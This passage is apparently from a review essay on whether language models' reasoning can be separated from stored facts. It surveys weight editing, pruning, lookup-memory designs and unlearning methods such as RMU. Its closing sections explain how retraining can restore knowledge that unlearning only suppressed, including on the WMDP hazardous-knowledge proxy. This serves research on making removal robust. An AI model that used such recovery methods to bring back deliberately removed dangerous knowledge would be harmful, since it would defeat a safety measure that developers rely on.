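| Quiz questions, open-book | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Average of 27 difficult tasks, mostly reasoning | 49.9 | 47.5 | 46.3 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet hardly affected closed-book recall but lowered the open-book score by more than five points. So recall is not always damaged first, and the pattern after the curvature edit depends partly on which directions that edit deleted. A double dissociation would require the reverse loss, in which the model loses the skill but keeps recall. This result is the closest the experiment comes to that, but not very close, because the loss was small and the model could still do the task. A single comparison is also weaker evidence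 than a large set of random changes would be.

Some of the reasoning tests were too hard for the model even before the edit, so they could reveal little damage. On one task, which requires keeping track of seven objects as people swap them, the model scored 15.2 percent before the edit and 16.8 percent after it, while guessing would give about 14 percent. On a task about closing brackets, it scored zero both times. Tasks the model could already do give stronger evidence that its reasoning survived. For example, its score on working out who is telling the truth in a chain of claims went from 82.4 to 82.8 percent.

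### Other layers and other data

Merullo and colleagues used a list of memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, trying up to three at a time, although the edit itself doesn't require such a list. They looked for settings that suppressed recitation and kept the model working in general. The search probably didn't create the gap between facts and logic, since they weren't looking for one, but a different choice of layers might produce a different gap. They also edited a smaller OLMo-2 model, which lost most of its memorised text too, but the comparison of facts with reasoning comes only from the 7B model.

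Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced the basic effect in much smaller networks, where they could calculate each layer's curvature exactly instead of approximating it with K-FAC. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, they trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels, which it could only memorise. When they kept only the 45 or so directions of highest curvature in the first layer, the network classified photographs almost as well as before but got fewer than 30 percent of the noise images right. The same procedure in the last layer didn't separate memorisation from ordinary classification at all.

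The separation also depended on which data the researchers used to measure curvature. In another experiment, they gave 10 percent of the photographs wrong labels. Across the whole network, curvature separated the wrong labels from the real task when they measured it only on correctly labelled photographs, but the separation broke down when they included the mislabelled ones.

Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on general text, in which arithmetic is rare. If the sample had contained many sums, the directions that arithmetic uses would have scored higher, and the edit might have kept them. Arithmetic may therefore rank near the bottom of the table as much because of the sample as because of the model. A developer could add examples of every skill worth keeping to the sample, but would have to think of all those skills in advance.

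Bernstein and colleagues also show that the method can't separate everything, even in theory. In a simple linear model, a useful feature whose signal is too weak mixes with the noise, so deleting the noise also deletes part of the feature. They present their results as support for the possibility of "intelligent yet ignorant" models, which can reason but lack particular information. They caution that larger models may behave differently. They also distinguish the procedure from unlearning, because it can't pick out individual items to forget.

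A more selective method turns the idea around. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, leave the high-curvature directions as they are and train the model to forget chosen material by changing only the flat ones. Suppose P_in and P_out are tables that delete the high-curvature input and output directions. Whatever change δ the training proposes, the model receives only

ΔW = P_out δ P_in

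On two standard unlearning benchmarks, models trained this way forgot the chosen material and kept other knowledge almost as well as a model retrained without that material. The method also limited the loss of general knowledge in separate experiments that taught models mathematics or programming. But the OLMo-2 results suggest that flat directions hold arithmetic and rare facts, so changing them may damage both. In the mathematics and programming experiments, Xiao and colleagues used only 256 samples of web text to identify the directions to protect, too few to represent many rare facts.

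### Did the memories leave the weights?

Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed anything, and they expect that further training could bring memorised text back, though they didn't run a relearning test. When they changed the position of the prompts, the average length of memorised text that the edited model reproduced doubled, from 6.6 pieces to 13.3, so at least some of the text must have remained in the weights. The amnesic patient D.A. also did better when the cue changed.

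The same doubt applies to the facts. The edit changed three layers, and a fact may be present in several others. The experiment measured how well a model reasons when some facts are hard to retrieve, which may differ from how well it would reason if they were gone.

### Washing out a list of facts

The curvature edit removes whatever is rare, whereas Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, started from a list of facts. They tested GPT-J on 332,036 statements from Wikipedia data, such as where a particular politician lives, and then tried to make it forget the 40,182 it could complete correctly.

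Their method, LaW, builds on the editing method MEMIT and also adds a change Δ to tables of weights in the MLP layers. Let K_w hold the keys of the facts to forget and K the keys of ordinary text. LaW looks for the Δ that makes

‖ΔK_w‖² as large as possible, while ‖ΔK‖² / ‖K‖² ≤ β

The double bars mean the sum of the squares of all the entries. The change should therefore disturb the layer's output as much as possible for the unwanted facts, but by no more than a set amount, β, for ordinary text. AlphaEdit, unlike LaW, allowed no disturbance for the keys it protected. The search works badly from a random starting point, so the researchers began with the change MEMIT would make to replace each answer with the end-of-text marker. Before changing each layer, they checked which facts the model still knew and concentrated on those.

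After washing, GPT-J could complete 13.9 percent of the 40,182 facts, compared with 25.4 percent after MEMIT alone. Its score on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a story, fell from 68.3 to 65.7 percent. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, its score fell from 66.3 to 64.5 percent. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it fell from 62.3 to 59.5 percent. Several methods that trained the model away from the facts ruined the model.

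Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that knowledge and reasoning can be separated. The forgetting is impressive, since the model lost more than 34,000 facts and kept about 96 percent of its scores. But the evidence about reasoning is thin, because a model with the sheep problem could pass all three tests. None of them needs more than a step or two of reasoning, ARC-Easy largely tests knowledge of science, and none involves arithmetic, the skill that suffered most in OLMo-2.

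At larger budgets, removing facts also harms general language ability. The researchers tried three values of the budget, β, on the smaller GPT-2 XL with a different list of facts. The model started at 51.2 percent on LAMBADA. A budget of 0.1 left it with 43.2 percent of the facts and a LAMBADA score of 50.6 percent. At 0.2 it kept 12.6 percent of the facts and scored 47.1 percent, and at 0.5 it kept 2.4 percent and scored 31.7 percent. Removing the last tenth of the facts lowered the score by 15.4 points, compared with 4.1 points for all the facts removed before them. Either those last facts share directions with general language ability, or the method is too imprecise to find the directions they don't share.

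Washing is meant to scramble an answer more than to erase it. When asked about Magnus Carlsen's citizenship, one washed model output "Denmark" instead of "Norway". The correct country could still be stored in the weights.

### Pruning and smaller models

Pruning removes weights so that a model needs fewer resources to run, without targeting particular facts or skills. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned models with up to 33 billion weights and measured how much they could remove before average performance fell by 5 percent of its original level.

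| Test | Weights removable |
|---|---|
| Closed-book quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 30% |
| Closed-book questions from a second set (WebQuestions) | 40% |
| Open-book quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 50% |
| Open-book questions from a search engine (NaturalQuestions) | 60% |
| Open-book questions where the text contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Learning a simple rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Learning a decision tree from examples in the prompt | 70% |

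The last two tests are especially useful because the model can't answer them from memory. Jin and colleagues invented a rule for sorting lists of four numbers into groups, gave the model 32 examples and asked it which group another list belonged to. To check that these tasks weren't too easy to fail, they made the lists longer until the models could barely learn the rule. Pruned models still did about as well as complete ones.

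Results on questions that contradict a known fact are harder to interpret. A model has to answer these from the text instead of its stored facts, which is easier when it has fewer of them. One pruned model improved by 9.7 percent, so some of its apparent robustness may come from losing facts.

Training a smaller model from the start had similar effects. Replacing a model of 30 billion weights with one of 13 billion from the same family, trained on the same amount of text, reduced closed-book performance by more than 5 percent. For open-book questions, a model with 6.7 billion weights was still good enough. Jin and colleagues suggest that each independent fact needs some weights of its own, while a single general mechanism could learn many kinds of rule from a prompt. If so, a small model with access to documents could provide the skills cheaply while storing fewer facts.

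The researchers also pruned the MLP and attention layers of one model separately. Removing 60 percent of the MLP weights harmed recall 14 percent more than removing 60 percent of the attention weights, but learning from the prompt depended about equally on both. The recall result agrees with the evidence that facts are stored disproportionately in MLP layers, but a developer couldn't clear those layers without also harming the model's ability to learn from the prompt.

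### When pruning harms reasoning first

Later studies of pruning seem to contradict this. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) removed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with a common pruning method. The model kept 84 percent of its performance on tests they classify as knowledge but only 40 percent on reasoning. Its score on GSM8K fell from 76.8 to 19.5.

Much of the difference comes from the tests. The knowledge tests are multiple-choice, so a model that had forgotten everything would still get some answers right. On MMLU, which has four options per question, the score fell from 61.4 to 40.6 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model kept only 43 percent of its advantage over guessing, close to the figure for reasoning. GSM8K problems also take several steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. They involve a lot of arithmetic, which the curvature edit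 harmed as well.

In another of their results, a compressed version of the same model had half its layers removed and was then trained to imitate the original. It scored 60.9 percent on MMLU, which is too high to explain by guessing and almost as high as the full model's score, but only 30.0 percent on GSM8K. This looks like the reverse loss, with facts intact and a skill badly damaged. But the imitation training may have restored lost facts, and MMLU only requires recognising the right answer among four, which is easier than recalling it.

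*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length, on tasks that included closed-book questions without answer options. Pruning away half the weights of a 70-billion-weight model halved its score on those questions, from 13.3 to 6.7 percent. Its score on a hard mathematics competition fell even further, from 65.6 to 23.3, while its score on a logic test fell only from 79.8 to 71.6. The order is close to that in OLMo-2, where logic also survived while recall and mathematics declined, even though pruning and the curvature edit choose what to delete differently.

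How much reasoning survives also depends on what the pruning method tries to preserve. Standard methods run sample text through the model and keep the weights that matter most for processing that text. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* that pruning harms reasoning models so much partly because the sample contains none of the long working that these models write for themselves. Adding that working to the sample improved the pruned models significantly. Von Rad and colleagues likewise raised the reasoning scores of pruned models by up to 50 percent with a more suitable sample.

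## How much does skilled performance depend on stored facts?

The curvature edit weakened OLMo-2's recall and left its logical reasoning almost intact, but a skill can survive the loss of facts and still work less well. A tester can measure this without damaging the model by giving it the same task twice, once about things it may already know and once about things it can't know because they don't exist.

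### One task in two worlds

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) presents two matching collections of more than 6,000 encyclopedia-style pages, generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One collection uses real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale, and every date moves by 39 years. General knowledge, such as the fact that hospitals have doctors, applies in both. To check whether a model could see through the invented names, the researchers told it that they stood for real things, asked it to identify them, and removed every page for which it answered correctly.

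They then wrote 1,200 pairs of questions that require combining two to four facts. For example, "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" (George Vancouver) is paired with a matching question about Derek Veylan, who comes from the city of Metronis. The gap between a model's scores in the two worlds measures how much it gains from stored facts. The table shows results for two of the models, scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the words of each answer match the correct one.

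| What the model gets | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real | Gemini 2.0 Flash, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 21.6 | 0.2 | 19.4 | 0.6 |
| Results of one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 |
| Results of repeated searches, with reasoning in between | 54.3 | 38.1 | 46.8 | 38.3 |
| Ten passages, including all the necessary ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | 75.4 | 80.3 |

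With the right passages in the prompt, the models no longer do better in the real world than in the invented one, so for this skill a fact in the prompt works as well as a fact in the weights. Both models did slightly better in the invented world, and two other models did about 10 points better there. Gu and colleagues suggest that stored facts can distract a model from the text in the prompt.

When GPT-5-mini had to find the passage with a single search, its gap between the real and invented worlds was 25.4 points, wider than the 21.4 points without any documents. The search system relied on a language model too, and it found 56 percent of the necessary passages in the real world but only 45 percent in the invented one. When a search failed, a model could also use what it remembered about Vancouver, but it had no memory of Metronis.

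### Finding a way without a map

The second task in *SynthWorlds* is harder to turn into an open-book test. The model has to get from one page to another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps. In one version it sees only the links, and in the other it can also read the pages.

Given only links, GPT-5-mini reached the target 50.8 percent of the time in the real world and 19.8 percent in the invented one. Adding the page text raised the real-world rate slightly, to 52.3 percent, and the invented-world rate much more, to 30.6 percent. Across all six models, the gap between the two worlds was 15 to 31 points without the text and 9 to 22 points with it.

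Choosing a link depends on pages the model hasn't opened yet, which the text of the current page doesn't describe. A model looking for the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and would probably link to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. Gu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini brought in at least one outside name like this in 48 percent of its steps when it saw only links, and in 35 percent when it could read the pages.

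The model navigates badly in the invented world because it doesn't know which options are worth trying there. Nobody can supply that knowledge in advance without more or less solving the task. The model has the same weights in both worlds, so the failure doesn't show that it lacks the skill of navigating.

### Fictitious twins

Familiar facts sometimes help a model even when the relevant document is in the prompt. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each document by replacing names, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent, so that casualties still added up to the stated total and events stayed in order. All nine models tested had the relevant document in the prompt for every question.

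On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, every model did worse in the fictitious version, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Eight of the nine models lost the most, up to 15.7 points, on questions that needed inference other than calculation or working with dates. Across all kinds of question, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, fell from 95.7 to 92.3 percent, so its error rate rose by more than three quarters, from 4.3 to 7.7 percent.

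When models failed reasoning questions in the fictitious versions, they gave the real answer only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the time. They should have done so more often if they had been reciting the real answers instead of reasoning. When the answer was the same in both versions, only three of the nine models did significantly worse at reasoning on the fictitious version.

Part of the loss may come from difficulty reading unfamiliar text rather than from reasoning. Tighidet and colleagues included questions whose answers are stated in the document, and all nine models got worse at those too. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, lost 7.8 points on these questions and 8.0 on the reasoning questions, so reading difficulty could account for most of its loss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.1 points on the stated-answer questions and 7.8 on the reasoning questions, which is harder to explain this way.

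More reasoning didn't remove the gap in accuracy between real and fictitious questions. Olmo 3 7B Think, which writes out its reasoning, beat a version that doesn't by 15.0 points on the real reasoning questions and 12.6 on the fictitious ones. Giving gpt-oss-20b more time to reason raised its accuracy at first, but the gap remained at every setting. Another experiment replaced only some of the names and numbers. In the models tested, accuracy fell until about half had been replaced, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. Text that mixes true and false statements about familiar things seems to be harder for models than text about an entirely fictitious world.

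Oddly, models did better on the real version in *MemoReason* but worse on it in *SynthWorlds*. The topics in *MemoReason* were famous, so models probably knew more about them, and the replacements also changed numbers, which may have made some passages less plausible. Another possibility is that converting a text might leave small oddities that make it harder to use, although both groups had people check the results. In both studies, models did better on whichever version came first. Gu and colleagues generated pages with invented names and then converted them to real ones, while Tighidet and colleagues started from real articles. Either way, when models are given the right text, the advantage of familiar facts is a few points, compared with about 20 points on closed-book questions.

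### Where reasoning and recall come from in the training data

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated which training documents had taught a model to answer questions. Without retraining the model, they estimated how much more or less likely an answer would become if one document had counted slightly more in training. They used these estimates to rank 5 million pretraining documents for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematical ones.

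The two kinds of answer depended on different documents, in different ways:

- **Overlap between questions.** A document that influenced one question about the slope of a line usually influenced other slope questions similarly, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap.
- **Presence of the answer.** The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 percent of the larger model's. For mathematical questions, the researchers found it only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger.
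- **Type of document.** Wikipedia and trivia mattered most for facts, while mathematics, code and the question-and-answer site StackExchange mattered most for reasoning. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope in code or in a formula.

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample included documents with the result of some step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but these documents weren't among the most influential. The models seem to have learned a method from many demonstrations rather than memorised each result.

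This supports separating skill from facts about particular things, but it complicates separating skill from written procedures. A document that gives the formula for a slope states a fact about how to do something, and documents of this kind were the ones that mattered. However, Ruis and colleagues studied how the models learned, and a trained model may no longer need to be able to state the formula. For example, the method Claude uses for mental addition differs from the one it describes.

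The sample also covered only a small part of the training data, so the models might depend on rare documents that it missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant. They tested only three simple kinds of mathematics. The results might be quite different in medicine or law, where reasoning involves many specific facts.

### Models that look facts up

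If a fact in the prompt can replace a stored one, a developer could train a model to store fewer facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* by excluding from the training loss the values that the model could look up. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *Co-LMLM*.

Suppose a training document contains "The university opened in 1862". An automatic annotator marks "1862" as a fact. The model learns to produce a lookup marker before it, but it isn't penalised for failing to predict the year itself. The language part of the loss is

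L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t outside the marked facts

Here p is the probability the model gives to the next piece of text, xₜ, given all the text before it. Because "1862" is left out of the sum, training doesn't directly push the model to store it. A second part of the loss trains the model to turn its internal state at the marker into a query. When the finished model produces the marker, a program finds the closest match in a database and inserts it into the text, and the model continues writing.

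The table compares an ordinary model with one trained this way. Both have 360 million weights and were trained on general web text. Scores are in percent.

| Model | TriviaQA (quiz questions) | PopQA (rare people and things) | SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | T-REx (completing a factual statement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Lookup model, database on | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
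| Lookup model, database off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 |

With its database switched off, the lookup model answered half as many quiz questions as the ordinary one, so it stores fewer facts itself. The two types of model scored about the same on standard tests of language understanding. With the database on, this tiny model scored higher on SimpleQA than Claude Sonnet 4.5 does on the public leaderboard.

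Some facts still got into the weights. The annotator missed 19 of 723 facts in a sample of documents, and other text can imply a fact without stating it. The model got a third of the T-REx statements right, which is a lot for a model that was supposed to look facts up in a database, though some of these may be guessable.

Limited storage capacity is another reason to keep facts outside the model. *KARLA* (2026) cites an estimate that language models can store about 2 bits of factual information per weight. At that rate, a model with 360 million weights can store about 720 million bits. The database that Feldman and colleagues built from Wikipedia alone has about 240 million entries, so the model would have about 3 bits for each. Identifying one year from the last thousand takes about 10 bits. Many entries must repeat each other, but a model of this size couldn't memorise them all.

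The experiment provides more limited evidence about skill, because a model with 360 million weights can hardly do multi-step reasoning and so had little of that ability to lose. Using the database also required judgement about when to look something up. Forcing the model to consult the database before answering raised its scores by up to 9.3 points, so it had often failed to look up facts it needed. It rarely misused the right fact once it had it.

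### A separate table inside the model

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in a larger model with Engram, the memory design that *EngramEdit* later used for editing. Engram gives a model a table of stored numbers, which it looks up by the last two or three pieces of text. A gate sets how much of the result the model uses, depending on the context. The study compared two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion weights each. Such models contain many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each piece of text. In one of the two models, the table replaced 17 of the 72 experts that the model could select.

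With the table switched off, the finished model kept 29 to 44 percent of its original scores on factual tests and 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. This is a sharper split than the curvature edit produced. But the model had never run without its table, and the researchers expected the sudden change to add noise to tasks that mix several abilities. They therefore focused on factual tests and reading comprehension, so the result provides little evidence about reasoning. *EngramEdit* describes a narrower test of the same kind. After 2,000 edits, recall of the new facts depended mainly on a small set of changed entries, which the words of each fact activated.

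The comparison between the two complete models is more surprising, because adding the table helped more with reasoning than with factual questions. Scores rose by 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, which test factual knowledge. They rose by 5.0 points, from 50.9 to 55.9, on BBH, a set of difficult tasks that mostly require reasoning, and by 2.2 on the school word problems of GSM8K.

Giving a model a table to store facts improved its reasoning more than its recall. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the table leaves more layers free for harder work. An ordinary model needs about six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" names one particular person, but a model with the table recognises familiar phrases sooner. Its fifth layer most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without a table. Another possible explanation, which they favour less, is that facts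 are part of reasoning, so having them readily available helps.

A test in which stored facts should be almost useless supports their explanation. The model had to find several planted items in a long text. Even when the researchers matched the two models for how well they predicted text after pretraining, the one with the table scored 97.0 percent and the other 84.2 percent. The table therefore probably helps at least partly by saving the model work. Performance was best when the table had 20 to 25 percent of the weights that are idle at any given moment, and got worse again with much larger shares. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) also describes work in which this kind of memory helped with some scientific reasoning problems and hurt with others.

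The table isn't a clean store of facts either, since its gate opens for "By the way" as well as for "Alexander the Great". Like the curvature edit, the design in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) separates the common from the rare rather than skills from facts. It uses a small core model for every input and adds four levels of memory, each updated 16 times less often in training than the one before. The rarest knowledge ends up in the deepest level, where other training is less likely to overwrite it.

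### Small models that read better than they recall

Ordinary small models show a milder version of the same pattern. In *SynthWorlds*, gpt-oss-20b scored 17.1 on closed-book questions about the real world, while gpt-oss-120b, from the same family but with about six times as many weights, scored 21.6. On questions about an invented world, with the right passages supplied, they scored 76.7 and 82.8. The smaller model therefore scored 21 percent lower on recall but only 7 percent lower on using facts it had just read. In *MemoReason*, where the models always had the document, the smaller model answered 87.7 percent of the questions about fictitious content correctly and the larger model answered 90.3 percent correctly.

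The two abilities can vary separately across model families. GPT-5-mini had the same closed-book score as gpt-oss-120b but scored higher on the invented passages, at 90.1. Its advantage can't come from knowing more about the real people and places in these questions. It may still know more about other things, and the closed-book questions also require combining facts, so they don't measure recall alone.

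None of these models reasons well with almost no factual knowledge. They are evidence that skill doesn't grow in proportion to stored facts, which is a weaker claim than that a model can be skilled without them.

### A compact core, or expertise made partly of facts?

These results may mean that a model could have a compact core of skills and look up facts when it needs them. Supplying the right passages closed the gap between the two worlds in *SynthWorlds*, and Feldman and colleagues' model used retrieved facts correctly nearly every time. The core would still need general knowledge. None of these experiments removed the knowledge that cities have namesakes or that parents are older than their children, and it is hard to see how a model could understand a passage without such knowledge.

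The other reading is that knowing many facts is part of being skilled. A doctor with a complete medical library still has to think of a disease before looking it up, and one who has never heard of it may not know where to start. The navigation results fit this reading well, because the models could read every page they opened and still chose worse links. Ryle's road distances also fit it, since a fact in workshop-possession is one that its owner can use without being asked about it.

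I expect the first reading to hold for tasks where it is clear which facts are needed, and the second for tasks where part of the work is finding that out. Translating a letter with a dictionary is mostly the first kind of task, and diagnosing an unusual illness is mostly the second.

 

A developer who removes a field's facts from a model and gives it a reference library should therefore test the model on tasks where it has to work out what to look up. An open-book test that supplies the right passage would not show whether the model has lost that ability.

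## After unlearning, is the knowledge gone or only hard to reach?

Pretraining a large model again without some of its facts is usually too expensive, so most unlearning methods adjust the weights of a finished model. Many of them can lower the model's score on questions about the forget set almost to chance. But a model may score low because the facts are suppressed rather than removed. Since 2024, researchers have developed better ways to distinguish suppression from removal, and they have usually found suppression.

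### Gradient difference and RMU

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve unlearning methods into three families. The first pushes the model's outputs away from the forget set, the second disturbs its internal activity, and the third trains it to reject the question. Gradient difference is a simple method of the first kind, and RMU is the best-known method of the second.

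Gradient difference lowers the loss on the retain set but raises it on the forget set, by minimising

L = −L_forget + αL_retain

α sets how strongly the method protects the retain set. Suppose the model gives "1948" a probability of 0.9 as the year the World Health Organization began. The loss on that word is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. Cutting the probability to 0.01 raises the loss to 4.6, and cutting it to 0.0001 raises it to 9.2. The loss has no upper limit, so the first term always rewards further damage, and only the second term limits it. With α at zero, the method becomes gradient ascent, which ruined Llama 2 in the comparison of editing with unlearning.

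RMU stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. As Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) describe it in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, it works on the model's internal activity at one chosen layer. Its loss has this form:

L = Σ_forget ‖h(t) − cu‖² + α Σ_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here, h(t) is the list of numbers at position t in that layer, and h₀(t) is the original model's list at that position. The vector u has a random direction, and c sets its length. The first sum is small when every piece of forget-set text produces the same meaningless pattern, and the second is small when all other text produces the same activity as in the original model. Training changes only the MLP weights in the chosen layer and the two layers below it.

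This formula does not include the answers to questions. RMU meets its objective if the upper layers receive noise whenever the text is about the unwanted subject. Those layers keep their old weights, along with any facts stored in them.

### WMDP, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

The 2024 paper that introduced RMU also introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Developers can't publish a test made of dangerous instructions, so the questions cover related knowledge that someone would probably need to do harm. A model that fails them probably knows less of the dangerous material too.

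A WMDP score is therefore indirect evidence. The benchmark tests knowledge close to what is dangerous, and it tests whether a model can recognise a right answer rather than use it. Ryle's weak chess player would likewise do well on a multiple-choice test about chess despite playing badly.

Some WMDP questions test a skill. For example, they give a short piece of code and ask which input would make it return a certain value. A model has to trace what the code does, because it can't simply remember the answer. WMDP mixes these with questions about facts, so a lower overall score doesn't show whether a model has lost facts or skills.

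### What it would mean for a fact to be gone

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the clearest definition of removal. Its example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the organization had begun in 1949, and every document in the training data gave that year, pretraining would have produced slightly different weights. An unlearning method has removed the fact only if, after unlearning, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two years was the true one. The weights may still vary from one training run to another, but only by chance.

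In symbols, Y is the answer, θ is the model's weights after training and U is the unlearning method. The method fully removes the answer if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely at the start, weights that would let an expert identify the right one with certainty carry one bit of information about it. Weights that would let the expert guess right 75 percent of the time carry about 0.19 bits, and weights that would let the expert do no better than chance carry none.

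This standard is strict because it puts no limit on the expert's skill or effort. A model can fail it and still pass an ordinary test. Suppose an unlearned model gives 1947 and 1949 a probability of 10 percent each, but gives 1948 only 0.01 percent. It will almost never answer correctly, but anyone who looks at the probabilities can see that it is avoiding 1948. Gradient difference pushes a model towards this state.

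The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge. Anyone who knows what the World Health Organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and no unlearning method could change that without removing much more. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that a model can also use related facts to infer one that seems erased, even when it has little confidence in those related facts. A developer may therefore have to remove many related facts to get rid of one.

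### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Nobody can calculate the mutual information for a large model, since that would mean pretraining it many times with different answers. Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test:

1. Collect facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year *Pac-Man* came out.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
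3. Retrain it on four fifths of them.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The relearning test shows the model some of the forgotten facts again and measures only its recall of the others. If the year of *Pac-Man* is no longer in the weights, learning about Juan Carlos won't bring it back. This test is stricter than H.M.'s maze test. He relearned his short maze faster than he had first learned it, but he was practising the same maze both times.

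Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mostly on Llama 3 8B. They used three collections of facts from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and part of WMDP. They considered only cases in which unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by at most 5 percent. In all of these cases, after being retaught some of the facts, the model recovered at least 88 percent of its accuracy on the others.

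That percentage is the unlearned model's score after retraining, divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. It isn't adjusted for guessing. If the original model scored 70 percent on four-option questions, for example, a recovery of 88 percent would mean a score of 61.6 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model would still have regained most of its advantage over guessing (81 percent).

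Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed because they had to protect the retain set. They made RMU stronger, and retraining still brought back most of the dates even when accuracy on the retain set had collapsed to 25 percent.

The researchers kept 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They dropped near-duplicates, because two questions about the same thing would have spoiled the test. They also dropped questions that test a skill, so the results concern only facts. The same test would be hard to build for a skill such as programming, because practice on some exercises teaches a model to do others.

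### The birthdays that did not come back

Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965", and then made the models unlearn them. The names and years were random, so a model could not infer one person's birth year from another's. An early version of the paper reported that retraining recovered these facts too. But a few names appeared in the data twice with different years, a mistake the researchers noticed because of a reviewer's question. After they replaced the duplicates, recovery fell below 35 percent for models that had unlearned through gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but it remained high for those that had unlearned through RMU.

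A recovery of 35 percent is close to what guessing would produce, so it doesn't show that a third of the birthdays survived. When the researchers gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned the birthdays, it scored at most 31.2 percent. Even if the original model knew nearly all of them, the unlearned one did hardly better than a model that had never learned them.

The test could also have missed birthdays that were still there, so Deeb and Roger tried it on a model in which they knew the birthdays were hidden. They taught the birthdays to the lower half of the network until it got 98 percent right, then froze that half and made only the upper half unlearn them. Accuracy on the unwanted birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83 percent. They warn that this way of hiding facts is artificial, but the result shows that the test can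 detect hidden birthdays. The failure to recover birthdays after gradient difference is therefore stronger evidence that they were gone.

This may be the best evidence so far that unlearning can remove facts and leave most other knowledge intact, but it applies to facts that the model had only just learned. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, whereas a fact from pretraining may have appeared in many documents and wordings. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. They recommend testing unlearning on pretraining facts, because invented facts can make a method look more thorough than it is.

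### Why one relearned fact brings back the others

Retraining a model on one unlearned fact, such as the year of a coronation, can restore an unrelated one, such as the year of an arcade game. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this happens because unlearning adds a single inhibiting mechanism, which suppresses everything in the forget set in contexts that trigger it. Retraining on some of the facts would weaken the mechanism, because the mechanism blocks the answers that training now rewards. Once it is gone, all the other facts would be accessible again.

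This is roughly what we would expect from RMU's loss. It trains the model to replace its activity with the same random direction for every text in the forget set, so a change that stops the replacement for some texts will probably stop it for the rest.

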